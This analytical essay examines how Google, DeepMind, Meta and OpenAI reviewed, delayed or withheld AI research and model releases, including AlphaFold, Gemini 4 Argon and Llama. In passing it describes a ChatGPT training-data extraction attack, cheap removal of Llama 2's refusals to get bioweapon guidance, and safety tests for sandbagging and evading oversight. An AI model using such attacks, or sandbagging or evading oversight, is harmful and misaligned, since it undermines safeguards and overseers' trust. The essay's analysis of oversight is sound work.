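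The paper came out in March 2021. Mitchell had expected people to find the survey boring, but Google's attempt to distance itself from it made it famous. The paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", and her lawyer said she had removed her real name on Google's orders. In slides for a talk titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) credits three more Google researchers whom the published paper does not name.

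Google then promised changes. Dean told staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify its rules. Google would use a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, and most papers would need no extra vetting. It also commissioned an outside assessment of racial equity in its AI organisation and put Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice-presidents, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI. Dean apologised for how the company had handled Gebru's exit. Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, according to Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*.

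These changes made the process clearer but not more independent. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Gebru had asked to know who reviewed a paper and how, but none of the reported changes gave authors that right.

### Google's public commitments

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published seven AI principles. It said its projects had to be socially beneficial, and it ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It also created an internal panel, the Advanced Technology Review Council.

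The Ethical AI team's work had some effect on products. Amazon and Microsoft sold face recognition for almost any purpose, including policing. With the team's help, Google instead launched a service that recognised only public figures, and sold it only to media companies it had vetted. Google gave up possible revenue by doing this, which is better evidence of good faith than its AI principles. But the principles mainly concerned what Google would build, and gave its researchers no enforceable right to publish criticism of the company.

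Google had closed its short-lived advisory council, an outside body that might have defended that right, in 2019. Meredith Whittaker, a Google employee who had helped organise a mass walkout over the company's treatment of women, later said that managers told her to abandon her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation* records her account.

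In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that democracies should lead and work with companies to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Google was far more open about this decision than about the sensitive-topics review, since it published the new text and its reasons. But people who had relied on the earlier pledge could not hold Google to it.

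### Later allegations against Meta and OpenAI

Meta faced similar accusations in 2025 over research on its social media and virtual reality products. In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), US senators described a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra advance review of studies on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. The letter drew on documents from six current and former employees.

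One of them, Jason Sattizahn, told the Senate in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that Meta tightened its control of research after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal findings in 2021. Sattizahn said that lawyers had to approve sensitive studies at every stage, and that Meta removed questions about psychological harm from Sattizahn's virtual reality research because it considered the answers too risky to know. If this is accurate, Meta went further than Google, because it prevented some results from being produced, while the known edits at Google changed how authors described their results.

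Sattizahn also alleged that Meta ordered researchers' evidence from Germany erased, which showed that adults had sexually propositioned young children in virtual reality. Meta replied that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It denied that its lawyers edited results, and said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) answered that the researchers had not interviewed the child or recorded any identifying details, and that the mother had consented. He added that the six employees had carried out many of the 180 studies.

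Another dispute concerns Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen looked at what happened when people stopped using Facebook. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes a filing by lawyers for school districts suing Meta. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely after a week off Facebook. The lawyers allege that Meta then cancelled further work.

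Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to the filing, staff had blamed the "existing media narrative" about the company. That objection could be reasonable, since people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But Meta could have published the result with that warning and let other researchers test it.

Courts have so far disagreed about the role of Meta's lawyers. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that they had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. The judge ruled that Meta could not keep the documents confidential because there was probable cause to believe it had sought the advice to hide potential liability or engage in fraud. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted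 or destroyed", Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports.

In January 2026 a federal judge in California declined to apply the same exception to certain Meta documents, as Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's appeal, an appeals court let the Washington ruling stand in July only because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error.

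In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states accused Meta at trial of covering up research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers, as Kerr (2026) reported in *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on its platforms to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement ended the trial without resolving whether Meta had hidden the research.

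There is less evidence about OpenAI. In December 2025 WIRED reported, mainly from unnamed sources, that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September, told colleagues in a farewell message that the economics team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. A spokesperson said OpenAI had hired a chief economist and expanded its economic research.

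### Misuse risk or embarrassment

A lab may withhold a finding to keep it from people who would use it to hurt others, but that reason does not apply to most of the disputed findings at Google, Meta and OpenAI. An attacker gains nothing from learning that people feel less lonely after a week without Facebook. Parents, users and regulators could act on that finding, so withholding it mainly deprives the people it might protect. In their defence, the three companies mainly cited weak methods, legal accuracy, privacy and the need for solutions, rather than the risk of misuse. These can all be honest reasons, but they are hard for outsiders to check without seeing the original work.

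Some findings, such as a serious flaw in a company's own product, are both dangerous and embarrassing. The part the company removes can help show which concern led to the edit. OpenAI held back GPT-2's weights but still published what the model could do and why that worried the company. Google's lawyers reportedly softened the warning in Carlini's paper, whereas a concern about misuse would naturally have led them to cut details of the technique and keep the warning.

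Sattizahn alleges that Meta restricted sensitive findings even within the company, so that researchers could not share them with colleagues who might have made its products safer. A lab worried about misuse would have good reason to alert the people who can fix the problem.

Readers of a published paper usually can't make either comparison, because they never see the draft. They have the same difficulty with the stricter publication rules that Google DeepMind later adopted. Simonite reports that in April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that company researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. Under that rule, readers of Carlini's paper would at least have known that Google's lawyers had edited it.

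## Google DeepMind, from AlphaFold to delayed papers and restricted models

Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google bought in 2014 and merged with its Google Brain team in 2023. In 2021 the lab gave biologists free use of AlphaFold, a very valuable tool. In 2024 it withheld the code for the next version, and by 2025 it was making some researchers wait six months to publish. In 2026 it kept its strongest language model from the public for about two weeks. Demis Hassabis ran the lab throughout, so these decisions are easier to compare with one another than with those of other companies.

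### Who reviews DeepMind's work

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, but the company never said publicly who sat on it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected the lab's request for a more independent legal structure. It also reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, an internal panel Google created after the Project Maven protests, would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

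DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee for individual projects. Schuett and colleagues credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind has described the committee as a group of staff from different fields who met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. This remit is broader than that of a university ethics board.

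*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the lab's two main review bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer co-chairs, checks research and collaborations against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safeguards for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Both councils answer to the company whose work they review. DeepMind describes them as evaluating and advising, which leaves open whether either could stop a release its executives wanted.

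### AlphaFold 2 and the case for wide release

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In November 2020 the system won an international contest, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

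DeepMind published the AlphaFold paper, code and weights in July 2021. A week later, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly all human proteins. They expanded it to more than 200 million structures the following year.

Some proteins are dangerous, such as ricin, a poison from castor beans. Viruses also use proteins to get into cells. Knowing these proteins' shapes might help someone make a toxin more potent or a virus more infectious.

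DeepMind's 2022 blog post *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* explains how the company handled this risk. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, security and ethics. They discussed whether AlphaFold could contribute to accidental or deliberate harm, alone or combined with other technologies. They also discussed how biologists would know which predictions to trust, and how to avoid widening the gap between rich and poor countries.

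DeepMind wrote that it was cautious at first, but the discussions persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make harming people with proteins meaningfully easier, because many practical obstacles would remain. Many of the experts argued that free and widespread access would do the most good. DeepMind also concluded that it would have to assess future advances separately.

That judgement seems sound for this system. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein whose sequence the user already has. An attacker would still need to work out which changes would make the protein more harmful, then produce it, keep it stable and deliver it. Not knowing a protein's shape would hold back few people capable of all this, but it held back a very large number of legitimate biologists.

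Withholding the system might not have achieved much anyway. DeepMind outlined its method in a talk after the contest but released no code for more than seven months. Meanwhile, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate, and published it on the same day as DeepMind's paper. As with GPT-2 and Grover, outsiders without access to the original built their own version.

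The review took place before the release and involved people from outside the company, which makes it one of the better processes among these cases. One visible result is that AlphaFold gives a confidence score for every part of a structure, because biologists had stressed that they needed to know how far to trust each prediction. The discussion of misuse led to no comparable change in the product, because its conclusion was that DeepMind could go ahead. The public account of that discussion comes from DeepMind itself, which published it 14 months after the release.

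DeepMind gave up possible licence fees by giving AlphaFold away. It initially barred commercial use of the weights but lifted that restriction in January 2022. DeepMind gained great prestige from the release, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The release was generous, but a lab that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

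### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Hassabis founded in 2021 and also runs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns both. The two companies released AlphaFold 3 on much tighter terms.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
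|---|---|---|
| Paper | July 2021 | May 2024 |
| Code | Same day | November 2024, for non-commercial use |
| Weights | Same day, with commercial use allowed from January 2022 | From November 2024, to academic researchers who apply and whom Google approves |
| Free online service | Database of finished predictions, for any use | Server that makes a limited number of predictions a day, for non-commercial use |

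*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper with a written outline of the algorithm instead of the code, although its policy normally requires authors to share code. Ten scientists argued in an open letter, later signed by hundreds of others, that nobody could properly test or build on the paper's results through a server with a daily limit. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

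Within days of publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so in November. The model's terms of use forbid users from training similar models on its predictions.

DeepMind and *Nature* gave both safety and commercial reasons for the restrictions. DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts, including biosecurity specialists, on the capabilities and risks of successive AlphaFold models. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considered possible biosecurity implications in such decisions. The concern about biosecurity was more reasonable than it was for AlphaFold 2, because a system that predicts how a drug attaches to a protein can also predict how a poison does.

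DeepMind also had a commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, told *Nature*'s news team that the lab had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. That January, Isomorphic had signed agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth almost $3 billion.

The restrictions help to separate the two motives. The bans on commercial use and on training similar models protect Isomorphic from competitors but would not deter someone intent on poisoning people, who would have no reason to obey a licence. The server accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, which kept drug companies from testing their own candidates and might also have hindered someone looking for a new toxin. Only the rule that researchers must apply for the weights looks much like a safeguard against misuse, since it lets Google refuse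 applicants it does not know.

DeepMind's quick promise to share the weights with academics also suggests that it had withheld them mainly for business reasons. The biological risk had not changed in the few days since publication, so if the lab had withheld the weights because it thought them dangerous, a protest about reproducibility was a poor reason to share them. It may have planned an academic release all along, but then it could have said so when it published the paper.

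The restrictions also soon stopped being a barrier. Other groups, including the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery, released similar models before DeepMind released its code. Later in November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which anyone could download and use commercially.

### The 2025 publication rules

For some time, DeepMind's leaders had been preparing people for less openness. In January 2023 Hassabis told TIME that the field would have to start thinking about "freeloaders", including countries, that read others' research without contributing any. A month later, according to The Washington Post, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. OpenAI had recently released ChatGPT, which relied on a model design that Google researchers had published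 in 2017.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. Papers on generative AI that the lab considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the report, three former DeepMind scientists said the lab was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed weaknesses in Google's Gemini models compared with rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

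The evidence of a commercial motive is unusually clear because DeepMind itself mentions competition in its defence. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times the changes were meant to protect the company's lead. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that makes AI tools for scientists, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. The release of AlphaFold 3 had already supported her point to some extent.

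A company is entitled to keep its inventions private, and doing so can incidentally reduce misuse. But a fixed six-month wait is a poor way to reduce misuse, because when a paper is embargoed for being strategic, nobody has the task of building a defence in the meantime. Withholding evidence of Gemini's weaknesses is closer to Google's treatment of sensitive topics in 2020, since customers are the main people who would use that evidence.

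One disputed paper does involve misuse. A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the lab had blocked research revealing a vulnerability in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind denied that the lab blocks papers on security flaws, and said it routinely publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw.

DeepMind's earlier record supports the second part of that reply. In 2023, researchers from DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output parts of its training data. They included Nicholas Carlini, whose earlier paper Google's lawyers had edited. The team told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing in late November, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. This shows that DeepMind could responsibly publish an embarrassing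 flaw in a rival's product, but not what happened to a different paper under stricter rules. If the employee's account is right, DeepMind kept a security flaw from researchers who might have studied it in order to protect its relations with another company, though it could still have told OpenAI privately.

Because these rules are internal, DeepMind can tighten or drop them without announcing it. Its published policies, such as the Frontier Safety Framework, cover models rather than papers, so they can't show whether the six-month embargo still applied in 2026.

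### The Frontier Safety Framework

DeepMind has been more open about how it assesses its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the framework's first version to May 2024, the second to February 2025 and the third to September 2025. The framework names "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the lab adds safeguards. One level concerns how much help a model could give someone planning a major cyberattack.

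The third version covered risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also took an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applied safeguards before a model reached a critical level, and that its assessments included an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

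In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. One of these covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and to understand its own circumstances. The framework also distinguishes security measures, which protect the model's weights from theft, from deployment measures, which limit what users can do with the model. A lab needs both, because a filter on its online service can't stop someone who has stolen the weights from misusing the model.

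### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

A framework is of little use to outsiders unless the lab also reports its test results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, says these included promises to publicly report models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing.

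Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, advertising that it beat competitors on industry tests by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, at the time. Three weeks later it published a six-page card, which one expert on AI governance called "meager" and "worrisome". In June, Google disclosed in a longer report that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level. People deciding whether to rely on a model, or how to defend against it, would want this information when the model is released.

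In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by the activist group PauseAI. They called the delay a "failure to honour" Google's commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside testing and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had been involved.

DeepMind told Nolan that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. This answered one of the letter's questions, five months after the release, but DeepMind did not say when the institute had received the model or what it had found.

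Part of the dispute was about what counts as a release. In April, Google had told TechCrunch that it considered the March version experimental and would publish a model card when it made the model generally available. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Their definition is better for judging misuse risk, because an attacker can do as much with an experimental model as with a finished one.

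The charge that Google broke a promise is harder to prove. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on each model, and they allow companies to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Google could therefore argue that it had kept to the wording, but a safety report published three weeks after the model can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in those weeks. Other companies also disclosed little. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

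Google published its later cards more promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day the lab launched the model, so the card wasn't late. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the lab promised more information than in previous cards, and it published a separate report on its framework tests that month. The lawmakers' letter may have contributed, but new laws in California and Europe also gave companies reasons to report on time.

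### The restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, but said it would not yet offer it to the public. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, described a model for programming, office work and cyber defence, and wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach".

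Google's main worry about its Argon model was that hackers would misuse it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Argon is very good at finding and fixing critical software flaws, and attackers can exploit the flaws it finds. Google first gave the model to vetted cybersecurity experts, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. It said it would gather feedback from testers before a wider release. Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations.

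Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These refusals can also hinder defenders, because testing a hospital's systems involves many of the same steps as attacking them. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that members of Google's Fairwind Program could use the model without these guardrails. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

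This is a form of structured access in which the lab adjusts the safeguards to the user. Vetting matters much more under this approach, because one dishonest or careless member could do more damage with the unguarded model than an ordinary customer could with the public one.

The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second *Gemini 4 Argon* post. That left defenders little time to get ahead of attackers. Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. But two weeks may be long enough to test whether people can easily get round a model's refusals. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that Google would expand access, starting with AI Ultra subscribers, once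 it was convinced that Argon was robust enough. The limited launch therefore probably served more as a final test of the safeguards than as time for defenders to fix software.

Google published much more evidence for Gemini 4 Argon than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did so by the time the public got the model. Google last updated Argon's model card on 13 October, the same day that Dragan and Popa (2026) set out the company's approach to safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation; how well the safeguards withstood attempts to bypass them; and whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly. The lab also found that Argon did not significantly speed up AI research from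 start to finish, although it was automating parts of the work.

A long report on a model does not necessarily explain why the company restricted it. To judge the 13-day restriction, an outsider would need to know which safeguards Google doubted on 30 September, what the testers found and what Google changed as a result. Even if Google changed nothing, the delay may still have been sensible, because Google could not have known that in advance.

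Two weeks without Argon on sale could have lost Google customers, since Schenck mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in the preceding days. But the announcement let Google publicise Argon's test scores while the model was unavailable, and the restriction was good advertising, as it had been for GPT-2. The timing was also convenient. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the chief executives of Google and Anthropic had been at the White House the day before, where technology leaders signed a voluntary accord to police the risks of their own AI systems. The short delay was therefore weak evidence of restraint, though stronger than a statement of principles.

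### Whether outsiders can recognise private deliberation

Labs have good reasons to hold some of these discussions in private. A public meeting on how to misuse AlphaFold would have given attackers ideas, and experts may speak more frankly when they will not be quoted. So a lack of public debate before a decision does not by itself show that a lab was careless.

A careful lab and a careless one can make the same release, so an observer can't infer from the AlphaFold 2 release how careful DeepMind was. If DeepMind had consulted nobody and released it because scientists wanted it, the paper, the code and the database would have looked much the same.

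DeepMind's account of the consultation is better evidence because more than 30 people outside the company knew whether it had asked for their advice, and any of them could have objected if it had misrepresented the discussion. The account would have been even stronger evidence if DeepMind had published it with the model, before it knew whether the release would succeed.

A lab can also show that it deliberated by imposing restrictions that fit the danger it describes. Argon's limited launch fits fairly well, since the stated danger was hacking and the first users were people who defend against hackers. AlphaFold 3's licence fits poorly, because its main prohibitions would have hindered drug companies far more than people trying to make poisons. DeepMind may well have discussed biosecurity at length with its 50 experts, but most of its restrictions would have made sense without that discussion.

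Withheld papers are much harder to judge. When a DeepMind paper doesn't appear, the lab may have found a real misuse risk, protected a product or avoided annoying a competitor, or the researchers may never have finished it. Outsiders usually don't know the paper exists, so they can't ask about it. DeepMind could partly fix this without revealing anything dangerous by publishing a yearly count of the papers it delayed or blocked, broken down by reason. The count would still depend on DeepMind's honesty, but its own researchers could recognise a false one.

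## Meta's open releases and its later restrictions

While Google DeepMind was becoming less open, Meta argued that openness was the responsible choice. From 2022 to early 2025, it let outsiders download the weights of its main language models. In April 2026, it kept the weights of its next major model, Muse Spark, private, but it began publishing weights again in August.

Meta calls these releases "open source", but "open weights" is more accurate because the company doesn't publish most of its training data and often limits how people may use the models.

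### The argument for openness

In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls Meta, argued that open models should be safer because many people can examine them, according to the extracts in *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source AI*. He also wrote that openness would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (Fortune, 2025).

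Releasing a model's weights has the benefit of letting outside researchers run tests that a company might not allow on its own service, as Grover's developers wanted to do with GPT-2. But most of this scrutiny comes after the release. An update can fix a flaw in ordinary software, but if someone finds that a model is good at helping people poison others, those people can keep using the old copy.

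A company can give billions of people access to a model through a free online service, without releasing the weights. Releasing the weights also makes users independent, because Meta can't later raise the price, change the model or cut them off. That protects users against a powerful company, but it also means Meta can't cut off a fraudster.

On misuse, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Time that not all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Meta's to strengthen their hold on power.

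Zuckerberg expanded the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He expects wide access to reduce the threat of hacking too, because people would use the models to secure their own systems.

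The comparison is fairly good for software, where the skill that finds a flaw also helps fix it, although defenders still need time to install the fixes. It is weaker for biology, because a model that helps someone make a virus more infectious doesn't also provide a vaccine. Zuckerberg acknowledged that this risk calls for "additional humility", and proposed that governments control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster.

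### Galactica, November 2022

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, with a public web demonstration. Its training data included scientific papers, chemical formulas and protein sequences. According to *Galactica* (2022), the largest version scored 20.4% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size.

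Users soon found that Galactica also wrote convincing nonsense. It produced an encyclopaedia article on the history of bears in space and attributed made-up papers to real scientists. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew. He found that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative, and he called the model dangerous. Meta took the demo down after three days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it".

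Before the release, Meta's researchers tested the model for stereotypes, toxic language and common misconceptions, and it generally did better than earlier models. These tests couldn't show how often it would invent references or what someone might do with large numbers of plausible fake papers. They also didn't cover dangerous uses of chemistry or biology, although the model was trained on material from both fields.

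Meta could withdraw the demonstration because it ran on Meta's own computers. It left the weights available to researchers.

### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Meta was more cautious with LLaMA, announced on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan, allowing anyone to download them.

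LLaMA was unusually capable for its size. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which was more than ten times as large and whose weights OpenAI kept private. Within weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops.

In the LLaMA paper, Meta's researchers tested the models for toxic language, stereotypes and false statements, and found that larger models tended to produce more toxic language. They acknowledged that these tests were not enough to understand the risks fully, and hoped that releasing the models would help others reduce these problems. They did not test whether LLaMA would help someone run a scam or write malicious software. The main protection against deliberate misuse was therefore the application process, which could fail if a single recipient shared the file.

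In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before the release and what it had done to prevent abuse. In one of their examples, LLaMA wrote a letter pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write.

Meta had defended its approach after the weights leaked. It said that some people had tried to get round the approval process but that the release still balanced responsibility and openness, and it asked websites to remove copies. Six weeks after the senators' letter, it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC that current models were "quite stupid" and that the hype had run ahead of the technology.

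After LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta tested Llama 2 more thoroughly. More than 350 people, including cybersecurity specialists, tried to make it produce harmful material. But Meta stopped trying to control who got the new model's weights.

### What an open release asks of a review

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, Meta can't see how they use the model or make them install a safer version. It can sue someone who breaks the licence, but only if it can find them. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had no practical way to prevent it.

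Removing a model's safeguards can also be cheap. In 2023 researchers reported spending less than $200 to train a version of Llama 2 to stop refusing harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities.

Before an open release, reviewers have to test the model with the changes an attacker might later make. They should remove its refusals, train it on dangerous material and connect it to other software. They also have to allow for better methods people may invent later. Above all, they need to decide in advance which results would stop the release, because they can't reverse it if they are wrong.

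In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg suggests adjusting the strategy if harmful cases begin to appear, because bad actors have rarely made harmful compounds even though they have long been able to. This argument is weak because a company can adjust a model it offers through its own service, but once it has published the weights, it can only change its next release.

### The standard of added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes judging open models by their "marginal risk", meaning how much they add to the risk from closed models and existing technology such as web search. This test is narrower than asking whether anyone could misuse a model, which few releases would pass because almost any useful tool can help a criminal.

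*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method in six steps, illustrated here with the senators' scam letter. First, an assessor describes the threat, such as a gang sending letters to thousands of parents. The second step is to find out how common this fraud already is, and the third is to identify existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks. Fourth, the assessor looks for evidence of how much the weights would add to the risk. They add little to a single letter, which the gang could write itself, but might add a lot if they let the gang write a different letter to every family without a company monitoring its use. Fifth, the assessor considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and sixth, states any assumptions and uncertainties.

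*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* surveys seven common types of misuse and finds that the evidence of added risk is weak for several of them. That was a fair criticism of people who had assumed the worst, but those risks could still be large. The paper also dates from early 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

Zuckerberg used a version of this standard in 2024, when he wrote that people should compare a model with what they could quickly find through Google. At a Senate forum in September 2023, the technology critic Tristan Harris said his team had removed Llama 2's safeguards for $800 and got it to explain how to make a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that the information was already online. That answer is reasonable if the model only repeats what is on a web page, but less convincing if it can also explain the steps to a beginner and correct their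 mistakes.

Before releasing Llama 3.1 in 2024, Meta tried to measure how much the model would help attackers. In one study, pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with the model as well. In another, 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges with and without the model. Meta reported no significant improvement from using the model in either study. These experiments addressed misuse far more directly than the tests of the first LLaMA had. But writing a plan is only part of an attack, and small studies can miss a modest effect.

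The result also depends on the baseline. As with OpenAI's comparisons between versions of GPT-2, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first.

### The Frontier AI Framework

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which set risk limits covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. According to IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*, a "high" risk model would significantly help someone carry out one of the attacks Meta had described, while a "critical" one would "uniquely enable" such an attack. In version 1.1, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk.

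The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected that "uniquely" was unclear, since if two companies' models could each help someone build the same weapon, perhaps neither would count. It also criticised a rule that a model crossed a threshold only if it had all the abilities an attack required, since help with one difficult step could make an attack possible.

In April 2026, Meta revised the policy, renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and added the risk that people lose control of an AI system. A model reaches the high level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to an attack. Meta considers an outcome "net new" only if people couldn't achieve it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This is a better baseline than the latest rival model would be, because a dangerous release by another company doesn't make one by Meta acceptable.

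In the new version, Meta removed the explicit promise to stop development from its description of the critical level. It now says that it will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". It still requires tested safeguards before development continues, so the practical difference may be small, but outsiders could have checked a promise to stop more easily.

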